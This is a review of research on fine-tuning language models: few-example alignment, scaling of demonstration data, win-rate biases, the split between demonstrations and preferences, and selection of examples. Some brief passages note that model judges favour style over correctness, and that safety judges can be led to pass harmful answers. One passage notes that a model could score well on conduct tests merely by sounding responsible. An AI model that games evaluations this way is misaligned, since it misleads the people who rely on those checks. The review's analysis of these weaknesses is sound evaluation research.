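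GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 hostile ones. The Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63 with the URIAL prompt, compared with 4.44 for the official version tuned on demonstrations. The Llama 2 70B base model scored 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF-trained chat version. The prompt raised the Llama 2 7B base model's score from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues inferred that tuning a strong base model may matter less than people had thought. They still expected models to need tuning for coding, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

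Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) evaluates URIAL on more base models with MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The table gives scores for the first question and the follow-up.

| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
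| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 7.49, then 5.86 | 7.31, then 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61, then 6.61 | 7.37, then 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84, then 4.65 | 8.29, then 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71, then 5.09 | 8.96, then 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96, then 5.04 | 8.96, then 9.03 |

The prompt matched the tuned version on first questions for only two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their own tests. It did much worse on follow-up questions, which its three examples didn't cover. Adding a second exchange to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA had improved in a similar way when 30 conversations were added.

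Some of URIAL's success also came from the settings for generating text. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions, against 7.00 with the full prompt. The three examples therefore contributed less than they first seemed to. But the result still supports the idea behind using so few examples, since the base model could already answer questions fairly well.

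Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that the model picks up much of the style from the sample answers alone. When they deleted the sample questions and kept the answers, the score barely changed, at 6.94. When they replaced the answers with answers to unrelated kinds of questions, the score fell to 4.13, well below the score with no examples.

Adding examples to the prompt stopped helping after 10 to 30. Fine-tuning on examples from the same high-quality collection kept improving the scores up to 4,000 examples, the largest number tested. A few examples can evidently show a model how to answer, but these results give no evidence that it can't use more.

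### Reasoning keeps improving with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the hypothesis. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing numbers of demonstrations, from 100 up to 10,000 or more where the dataset was large enough. The tasks were grade-school maths, coding, following detailed instructions, and multi-hop questions, which require one fact to find another. On every task, accuracy followed a power law:

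P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for 7,500. Using ten times as many examples multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or about 1.35. In coding, b is 23.43, so ten times as many examples raise accuracy by only a tenth.

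The formula describes steady but diminishing returns, with no plateau. It can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. Each curve also rests on only about five dataset sizes, so a different slowly rising curve might fit as well. But the rise is clear, and the maths trend was similar on a private test used to check for leaked questions.

The base model also matters a great deal. On the fitted curves for maths, Llama 3 70B reaches about 53% after 100 examples, while the 8B model reaches only about 47% after 1,000. This fits both the view that pretraining supplies most of the ability and Solaiman and Dennison's guess that larger models need fewer examples.

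To find out what models learned from extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of error. The training answers split each problem into smaller questions before giving a final answer. The models had largely learned this format after 100 examples, and formatting errors then levelled off. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

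The hypothesis is about right for format, but a model can follow the format perfectly and still get the answer wrong. It is less clear whether the later examples taught new reasoning or only made the model use what it had learned in pretraining more consistently. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both explanations. The practical result is the same for a developer deciding how many examples to buy.

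Their last experiment tested whether post-training can add knowledge. They collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most streams on Spotify in 2023. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on the events, the base model and one already trained on 2,700 examples of step-by-step question answering.

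| Starting model | Direct questions, before and after | Two-step questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8%, then 65% | 12%, then 37% |
| Already trained on step-by-step answers | 32%, then 81% | 27%, then 55% |

The direct questions were themselves the training prompts, so the gain there is mostly memorisation. The two-step questions are a better test, and the model with earlier reasoning practice made more use of the new facts on them. Both versions still invented details about the events. The 32% before training is surprisingly high for events the model should not have known about, so some answers must have been guessable. Even so, the experiment shows that a small set can add facts, which rules out the claim that knowledge comes entirely from pretraining. Almost all of it may still come from pretraining, since 100 news items are a tiny addition to what a model learns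 from trillions of words.

### What win rates measure

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. They measured accuracy and had GPT-4o choose the better answer, using the instructions from the LIMA paper.

| Task | Accuracy after LIMA | Accuracy after task examples | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
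|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-hop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

The task-trained model answered 46.5% of the maths questions correctly and the LIMA-trained model 14.7%, so the task-trained model was right and the LIMA-trained one wrong on at least 31.8% of them. Yet GPT-4o, the judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answer in all but 15.6% of the comparisons. It therefore preferred a wrong answer to a correct one in at least 16% of cases.

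The likely reason is style. The task-trained model had learned to write terse steps with a marker before the final number, while the LIMA-trained one wrote like a chatbot. On multi-hop questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model, so win rates aren't always misleading. But you can't tell from a win rate alone whether the judge favoured style or accuracy.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested a model judge by damaging good answers in different ways. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge also gave separate marks for style, safety, correctness and other qualities, and the style marks matched the overall scores almost perfectly. This match is weaker evidence than the score drops, because a judge that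 rates an answer highly overall may raise every mark.

These findings affect the case for small sets, because much of that case rests on judged answers. Zhou and colleagues found that extra Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement, but they used a model to score the answers. Feuer and colleagues compared many public fine-tuning sets on tests with known answers, covering knowledge, instruction following and safety. Larger sets and more varied prompts gave better results, and set size predicted the results better than curation method did. Only the judged benchmark didn't follow this pattern. The public sets differ in more than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adding examples, but it is consistent with the power laws.

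A win rate is a reasonable measure of whether people will like an answer, and many of LIMA's test prompts, such as requests for advice, had no single correct reply. But win rates are poor evidence of whether a model can do tasks that have a right answer.

### Measuring a task by the length of a program

Both sides of the dispute used words such as "knowledge" and "superficial" without exact definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that avoids these words. They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, how often each input occurs, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score on average:

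C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

The shortest program that solves 90% of school maths problems without using a model would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can use a model's weights θ. The difference between these two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

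Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in Python to adapt a model. Some put a few examples in the prompt, some fine-tuned the model on a set of examples, and others added a small set of extra trained parameters. Each program's length included the script and any data or parameters stored with it, but not the model or standard software libraries.

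They also used the model to compress the examples. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and one with probability 0.05 takes about 4.3. Text the model already expects therefore takes few bits. The compressed size is the SFT loss in different units, so an example the model would learn little from also adds little to the size of the program.

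The pretrained Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of grade-school maths problems with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), much of which was the script. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. Much longer programs brought no substantial improvement, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues took this as a sign that a near-perfect score might require far more information.

They also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on maths with any program. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 625 kilobytes. The score of the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept rising until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After post-training, both models came close to their best scores with programs of little more than a kilobyte, and those scores were higher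 than before. By this measure, pretraining makes a good score possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. But the developers had included training data for this maths test in post-training, which may explain part of the change.

### What the new definition settles

A short program can take a pretrained model most of the way to a good score, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but the last few points need much more data, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. Under this measure, both can be right, as long as the claim specifies a target score. The stronger claim that a few examples are enough for the best possible performance does not hold for maths under either approach.

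The new definition of "superficial" also leaves out style, so anything that fits in a short program counts, whether it is a polite tone, a method of calculation or 100 news items. Chen and colleagues had treated reasoning as deep because changing the output layer couldn't reproduce it, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial changes to that layer. They decline to say how short the program must be, or how high a score it must reach, for a change to count as superficial, which makes their version of the hypothesis hard to refute. They also can't estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they can't calculate what share of the necessary information comes from pretraining.

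The main limitation for someone building an example set is that a short program may take a lot of data to find. The programs with extra parameters were trained on the full dataset, which had 395,000 examples for maths, but only the resulting parameters counted towards their length. We therefore can't use a program's size in kilobytes to estimate how many examples a person has to write. Each program also handles only one task, while an assistant has to handle thousands.

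### Task scores and values

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the term "adapting" models rather than "aligning" them to avoid confusion with AI safety, and none of their main tasks tests values. Their measure could be extended by scoring a model's conduct instead of its answers to maths problems. Short programs may be enough there too, because if the pretraining text contains both careful and reckless medical advice, selecting the careful kind may take little information. The PALMS results are consistent with this.

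But the tests of conduct used so far may measure style, so a model could do well on them by sounding responsible. Chen and colleagues found that the chat and base models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that a new output layer was enough for a perfect safety score. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, cites work in which small changes to the wording led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless.

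Averages are also less informative about conduct than about skill. Task complexity depends on the mean score over a fixed range of inputs, so it hardly reflects a rare but disastrous answer or behaviour outside that range.

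## For the same effort, do demonstrations or preferences change a model more?

A developer who can afford 5,000 annotations could buy demonstrations, preference pairs or a mixture. The best choice depends on the budget, on what the model can already do, and on whether effort is measured in examples, dollars or hours of work. Researchers have mostly compared the options by fixing the total number of examples and varying the mixture.

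### Splitting a fixed number of examples

For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra and colleagues carried out more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. They varied the number of examples per task from 100 to 20,000, and the share of demonstrations from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. The remaining examples were preference pairs. Each model went through SFT on the demonstrations and then DPO on the pairs. For instance, a run with 10,000 examples and a 25% share used 2,500 demonstrations followed by 7,500 pairs.

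The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each task, the researchers took both kinds of data from the same source, either people or models, so that the source wouldn't distort the comparison. They measured accuracy on maths and instruction following. For summaries and helpfulness, they had GPT-4o compare the model's answer with a reference answer, so those results have the usual weaknesses of win rates.

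Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. Above that, mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, and results generally improved as the share of pairs grew, as long as some demonstrations remained. A second preference method, KTO, showed a similar pattern. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

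That last result is surprising because the larger set had more of both kinds of data. It had 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs, while the smaller set had 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs. More preference data therefore can't explain how the smaller set caught up. Either the extra demonstrations added almost nothing, or they made the model a worse starting point for DPO. In maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

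### The cold-start problem

Preference training did badly when it started from a base model, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. On the smaller models, DPO without any SFT brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough preference pairs, the larger models got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only slightly at maths. Using a tenth of the budget or less for demonstrations raised maths performance by 15 to 20%.

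One test problem shows what went wrong. A shopper is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. Raghavendra and colleagues printed the answers of four versions of the Llama model:

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | "$200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Clear steps, but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it, giving $94 |
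| 10,000 pairs | Numbered steps that repeated the same meaningless sum, with no final answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps and the right answer |

The researchers read 50 answers from each version and found the same general pattern. The model trained only on pairs attempted some reasoning, but it rambled and didn't learn the required format. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 446 for the model trained on the mixture and 457 for the training data.

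Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty on large moves away from the reference model, since the base model often gave a bare number and step-by-step answers were far from its normal behaviour. Weakening the penalty by lowering β helped slightly. The way they made the maths pairs may also have contributed. Both answers in a pair came from a model that had already learned the format from 1,000 demonstrations, so the pairs mostly contrasted better and worse step-by-step solutions, and seldom a step-by-step solution with a bare number. DPO can widen the gap between two such solutions while leaving both improbable, whereas SFT raises the probability of the format directly. Models can learn this format from about 100 demonstrations, so a small share of demonstrations is enough.

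This also means that the runs without demonstrations still depended on them indirectly. Making the preference pairs took 1,000 demonstrations, which the budget didn't count.

### What the same money buys

As mentioned earlier, GPT-4o annotation cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference pair. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference. At these prices, the two mixtures that performed equally well would cost:

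| | 5,000 examples, 25% demonstrations | 20,000 examples, 75% demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,250 | 15,000 |
| Preference pairs | 3,750 | 5,000 |
| Cost with GPT-4o | $7.00 | $40.00 |
| Cost with people | $3,138 to $3,763 | $10,850 to $18,350 |

The smaller mixture is much cheaper whether GPT-4o or people produce the data, but the financial case for preference pairs is weaker at human prices. A demonstration from GPT-4o cost twice as much as a preference. A demonstration from a person costs between 0.75 and 1.5 times as much as a preference, so it may even be the cheaper of the two. These human prices are for short, simple work. NADA's demonstrations took experts about a year and must have cost far more than a dollar each.

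Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a preference pair to ten times that price. After an initial round of SFT, more demonstrations were worth buying only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than preference pairs.

### How much the exact split matters

The budget study used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and only offline methods, in which the pairs are fixed before training. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extended it to models of up to 14 billion parameters and to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare.

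They found that, for most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best split. That margin is generous, since a model that solves 54% of maths problems would count as near-optimal if the best one solves 60%. Similar scores across splits can also mean that training achieved little. On helpfulness, Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after it, so almost any split would look nearly as good as the best. But preference data alone consistently did worse than the other splits in their tests of different prices, which supports the earlier finding about cold starts.

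Results were so noisy below 5,000 examples that the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next, and Wang and colleagues therefore left this range out of their main analysis. The claim that demonstrations work better below 1,000 examples is plausible, but the noise makes the exact crossover point doubtful.

They suggest a way to choose a split with little compute. A developer tries five splits on the smallest model in a family, finds the range of splits that score within 5% of the best, and takes the middle of that range. In their tests, the chosen split also scored within 5% of the best on a larger model in 94.3% of cases. All these experiments, like those in *Balancing the Budget*, trained and tested each model on one kind of task, so a general assistant may need a different mixture.

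### Making pairs from a few demonstrations

The budget studies treat demonstrations and pairs as separate purchases, but a demonstration can also be a source of pairs, on the assumption that it is better than anything the model would write. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, built a method called DITTO on this assumption. It needs fewer than ten demonstrations and works as follows:

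1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, and keep a frozen copy as the reference model.
2. Have the model write several answers, up to ten, to the prompt of each demonstration.
3. Form pairs by ranking each demonstration above all the model's answers, and the model's later answers above its earlier ones. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with a current answer, 20% compare it with an earlier answer, and 10% compare two of the model's own answers.
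4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the updated model.

With seven demonstrations and ten answers to each, every round produces 70 new answers that nobody has to judge. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the answers at the start instead of in each round, the win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. Running more than six rounds also made the results worse, probably because of overfitting.

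The first test of DITTO used seven texts from each of 20 people to train a version of Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4 then judged which of two new texts sounded more like the author. In a second test, 16 people recruited on Twitter each chose four email tasks. They wrote two sample emails for each of two tasks, starting from GPT-4 drafts if they wished. For the other two tasks, they compared emails from the different methods without knowing which method had produced each one. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

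| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | 16-person study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

Across the first two columns, DITTO beat SFT by an average of 11.7 percentage points with the same demonstrations. Its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant for emails and blog posts. The human study is small, and many participants were PhD students, but its 320 blind comparisons support the GPT-4 judgements.

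To compare demonstrations with ordinary preference data, one of the paper's authors wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of answers. Training on pairs from the original Mistral model brought no improvement relative to DITTO. Pairs from a version already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations helped, but 500 of them were not enough to match DITTO. At 30 seconds each, 500 judgements would take more than four hours, which is longer than most people need to write four emails.

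This suggests that demonstrations are the better use of one person's time when the goal is a personal style. But the test had only one labeller, who had helped develop the method, and only 20 comparisons for each condition.

DITTO also started from a model already trained to follow instructions. When Shaikh and colleagues gave the same kind of demonstrations to the Mistral base model, through prompting or SFT, it won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations can't teach both a personal style and general instruction-following. DITTO's few examples are enough partly because the model had already learned to follow instructions from a larger post-training set.

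### Turning 20 pairs into written instructions

A small number of preference pairs can also be useful without training. Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, had a language model read about 20 pairs and suggest rules to explain why the preferred answers were better. Their software merged similar rules, checked them against other pairs and ranked them. A language model then turned the best ones into a specification of 150 to 300 words, which goes before every user's message.

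They compared this specification with DPO on 1,000 pairs, using Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and seven datasets on subjects such as code, maths, therapy and general helpfulness. According to a model judge, the specification beat DPO on all seven, with an average win rate of 75%, although its 58% on general helpfulness was too close to 50% to establish a difference.

The 75% is somewhat inflated, because Krishnan and colleagues chose the best of three rule-writing models for each dataset after seeing the results. The average was 69% to 71% when the same model was used for every dataset. The specification won 70% of comparisons against the original model and DPO won 71%, so they were about equally good by that measure.

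The result also depends on the judge. On general helpfulness, with the same settings, another model judge gave the specification a win rate of only 29% against DPO. No people judged the answers, and the researchers tried only one DPO recipe, although DPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

Krishnan and colleagues report two sets of average win rates against DPO. In their text, the averages are 0.664 for ten pairs and 0.698 for 20. In their table, they are 0.639 and 0.650. Both sets are arithmetically correct, but the averages in the text cover five datasets, while those in the table cover all seven, including general helpfulness, where the specification did badly.

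Twenty pairs come out best either way, but this depends on one small dataset about factual humility. Its win rate was 0.93 with 20 pairs and 0.27 with 30, which looks like noise. Without that dataset, 30 pairs do best, averaging 0.633 compared with 0.603 for 20. The results give no good reason to prefer 20, though they suggest that going up to 50 brings no reliable gain.

It is also unclear how much the pairs contributed. The coding specification describes an expert Python developer who writes correct, runnable code, and a model could have produced much of this specification from a task description alone. Krishnan and colleagues did not compare it with a detailed prompt written without any pairs.

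They did check whether the rules helped a judge predict which answer people preferred. Average accuracy over five datasets rose from 77.3% to 80.6%, but the whole gain came from code security, where accuracy rose from 45% to 66.7%, while the average for the other four fell slightly. The method seems most useful when a preference depends on a few rules that a model wouldn't otherwise apply.

### What preference data can add

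A demonstration shows an acceptable answer but not the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that this matters most for safety, where a model has to learn that boundary precisely. A preference pair with one answer on each side gives more direct information about the boundary.

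They also argue against learning a reward from preference pairs alone, because demonstrations contain information about what people want too. Their method fits one reward model to both kinds of data, and they report the largest benefits when one kind is scarce or of poor quality.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, tested how much demonstrations can improve a model without human preferences. Like DITTO, their method pairs each demonstration with the model's own answer and treats the demonstration as better. It trains a separate reward model on these pairs, trains the language model to score well on that reward model, and repeats both steps.

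After two rounds of training on a large set of general conversations, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MT-Bench rose from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. The reward model's accuracy at choosing the preferred answer rose from 37% to 80% in ordinary chats, but fell from 62% to 49% on safety questions, about the same as guessing. The conversations probably contained few examples of when to refuse, and ranking them above the model's own answers couldn't supply that information.

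Preference training can also use the model's own mistakes. During SFT, a model learns to continue the demonstrator's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and, in the worst case, every token after the first mistake is wrong too. A 100-token answer will then contain about half a wrong token on average, and a 1,000-token answer nearly 50, which is about 100 times as many for an answer ten times as long.

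Zeng and colleagues cite theoretical results with this kind of growth as a reason to train on the model's own output. But the benefit depends on where the answers come from. RLHF and DITTO train on fresh answers from the model, while many DPO datasets contain answers from other models.

Third, preference training might make a model better than the people or models that supplied its examples. SFT can at best teach a model to write as well as the demonstrator. A preference shows which of two answers is better even if both are mediocre, so a model can in principle learn from the difference and surpass both. In the *Olmo 3* experiment, imitating the preferred answers made the model worse, but contrasting them with weaker answers improved it.

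Training on pairs made from the outputs of two models doesn't always work. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the reported average benchmark scores changed by less than 1% in either direction. The average fell by 0.14% for Olmo 2 1B, even though the prompts came from a collection designed for that model.

Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO can surpass the demonstrator under certain conditions. One condition is that the demonstrator must leave room for improvement, although the method assumes that demonstrations are always better than the model's answers. Their experiments compared how well DITTO and other methods matched a person's style or preferences, but did not test whether the model wrote better than that person. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tests, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from the summaries of a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Its win rate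 against the larger model rose from 24% with SFT to 33%, so it still lost to its demonstrator about two times in three.

### Is judging easier than writing?

The usual argument for preference data is that people recognise a good answer more easily than they write one. A reader may know which of two poems is better without being able to write either. The first PALMS attempt supports this, since it failed because of a researcher's own weak samples. When a model writes better than the people training it, judging its answers may also be the only practical way for them to give feedback.

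Shaikh and colleagues' comparison shows a weakness in this argument. A judge can choose only between the answers offered, so if the model never writes in the style someone wants, hundreds of choices between its usual answers reveal little about that style, while a single demonstration shows it immediately. Editing a draft into a demonstration can also be much easier than writing one from scratch.

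A choice between two answers also provides at most one bit of information. If two people agree 73% of the time, as the InstructGPT labellers did, and choose each side equally often, one person's choice provides only about 0.16 bits about the other's. A 150-token email might contain 300 bits, at two bits per token. Much of that is unrelated to the writer's preferences, but a few emails can still reveal more about them than several hundred choices.

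Judging is not always easy, either. Someone who compares two long proofs or medical answers may need nearly as much expertise as the person who wrote them, and a hurried judge may choose the one that looks better. The prices for human annotation that Raghavendra and colleagues cite don't suggest that judging takes much less work, though they come from different projects and are only a rough guide. The argument for preferences is strongest when quality is obvious to a reader but hard to produce, and when the model already writes some good answers.

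### What open recipes use

Developers of open models use far more demonstrations and preference data than the small-set experiments do. *Instella* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the size of the preference set for Olmo 2 1B. The table also includes Olmo 3 and the mixture used with NADA.

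| Model or mixture | Demonstrations | Preference data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | – | 378,301 pairs | *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* |
| Instella 3B | 2.3 million | 0.76 billion tokens | *Instella* |
| Olmo 3 Think | 2,268,468 | 200,000 pairs | *Olmo 3* |
| AMALIA | – | 478,000 pairs | *AMALIA Technical Report* |
| NADA with general data | About 2.94 million | 195,000 pairs | Sencar and colleagues |

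The Olmo 3 recipe has about 11 demonstrations for every preference pair, and the NADA mixture has 15. AMALIA's developers spent 76 hours on SFT and 12 on DPO, using the same 64 processors. All three put much more into demonstrations than preferences, whereas three preference pairs per demonstration often worked best in *Balancing the Budget*.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained each model for one task, while the open recipes are for general assistants, which need demonstrations of many tasks and formats. Human effort also does little to explain the proportions in the open recipes, since most of the Olmo 3 data came from models. AMALIA's developers followed the Olmo 3 method, starting with 200,000 prompts from their SFT data, then added preference sets for maths, instruction following and safety, including one made for the Portuguese cultural context.

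## Which examples should a small set contain, and how far can a large one be cut?

A developer who wants a small set can write it from scratch or select it from a larger pool. Selection costs much less per example, but it can't supply behaviour that the pool lacks. LIMA used both methods, and later papers have proposed many rules for selecting examples automatically.

### How selection rules score examples

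One way to choose examples is to have a model grade them. For AlpaGasus, a 2023 subset of Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo graded all 52,000 examples from 1 to 5, and the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 were kept. Such grades are coarse. When *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) applied the method to another pool, 55,530 examples tied for the highest grade, slightly more than the 54,888 it needed.

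Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) uses a model's loss instead. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give the formula as

IFD(Q, A) = loss on answer A given question Q / loss on A alone

Both losses are averaged per token. If an answer has a loss of 2.0 alone and 1.5 after its question, its IFD is 0.75. The rule keeps the examples with the highest ratios, where the question helps the model least in predicting the answer, because these should be the hardest to learn. But a ratio can also be high because the answer has little to do with the question.

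Diversity rules select examples based on the set as a whole. DiverseEvol represents each example as a list of numbers taken from inside the model, so that similar texts lie close together. It then repeatedly adds the example whose nearest neighbour in the chosen set is furthest away. ZIP instead selects examples that a file-compression program can't shrink much, since repetitive text compresses well.

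LESS selects training examples for a particular task and needs a few examples of that task. For each candidate, it computes how a training step on that candidate would change the model's parameters, and compares this with the change that would lower the loss on a task example. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, and averages the score over several stages of training. LESS saves memory by tracking only a small set of added parameters and compressing their gradients, but it still has to compute a gradient for every candidate. RDS+ takes less compute because it compares the model's internal states for the candidate and the task example instead of computing gradients.

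When there are several target examples, picking the highest-scoring candidates can fill the set with close matches to only a few of them. A round-robin avoids this by picking the best remaining match for each target in turn. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that picking the highest-scoring candidates did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks.

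### The 1,000 longest answers

The simplest rule is to choose the examples with the longest answers. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded most of these 3.5, too low for inclusion in AlpaGasus. GPT-4 then compared the fine-tuned model's answers, which averaged 225 tokens, with those of models trained on other sets.

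| Rival training set | Longest-answers model better | Tie | Rival better | Rival's average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 212 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% | 100 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% | 86 |

A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, gave similar results. The win over LIMA didn't hold for every base model, though. With Llama 2 13B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version by 44.3% to 36.2%.

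Model judges tend to favour long answers, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length explained the wins. Length can't explain much of the win over LIMA, since the two models' answers were about equally long. For the other rivals, they blocked the token that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens. The model trained on the longest answers still won easily, but this test is unfair to a rival that has to keep writing after finishing its answer.

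They then used prompts to even out the answer lengths, this time with Mistral 7B. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the longest answers, but its leads over the other two models shrank from 53 and 69 percentage points to 13 and 33. Length seems to account for more than half of the original advantage. In a human study, people told to ignore length preferred the longest-answers model to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgements. The human study did not include AlpaGasus or LIMA.

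AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, uses a statistical correction for answer length. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the benchmark fits a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero and averages the predictions to get the length-controlled win rate. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

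*Long Is More for Alignment* reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 3.16% for the model trained on the longest answers, 2.74% for LIMA and 2.69% for AlpaGasus, none corrected for answer length. The lead over LIMA is three or four prompts out of 805, and the longest-answers model wrote a third more text, so a length correction could easily remove that lead.

The length correction also has limits. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can estimate how good its shorter ones would be.

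Tests with right answers, such as maths and coding, avoid the problem. Xia and colleagues grouped similar examples into clusters and selected by token length within each cluster. On these tests, Llama 3 8B did better with this selection than with any of five random samples, although Qwen2 7B did not. Some models can evidently learn more from long answers, perhaps because they contain more text. The 1,000 longest Alpaca answers have about five times as many tokens as 1,000 average ones.

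Improving the selected answers had a larger effect than selecting them. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 answers, the trained model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter.

### Selection rules against random samples

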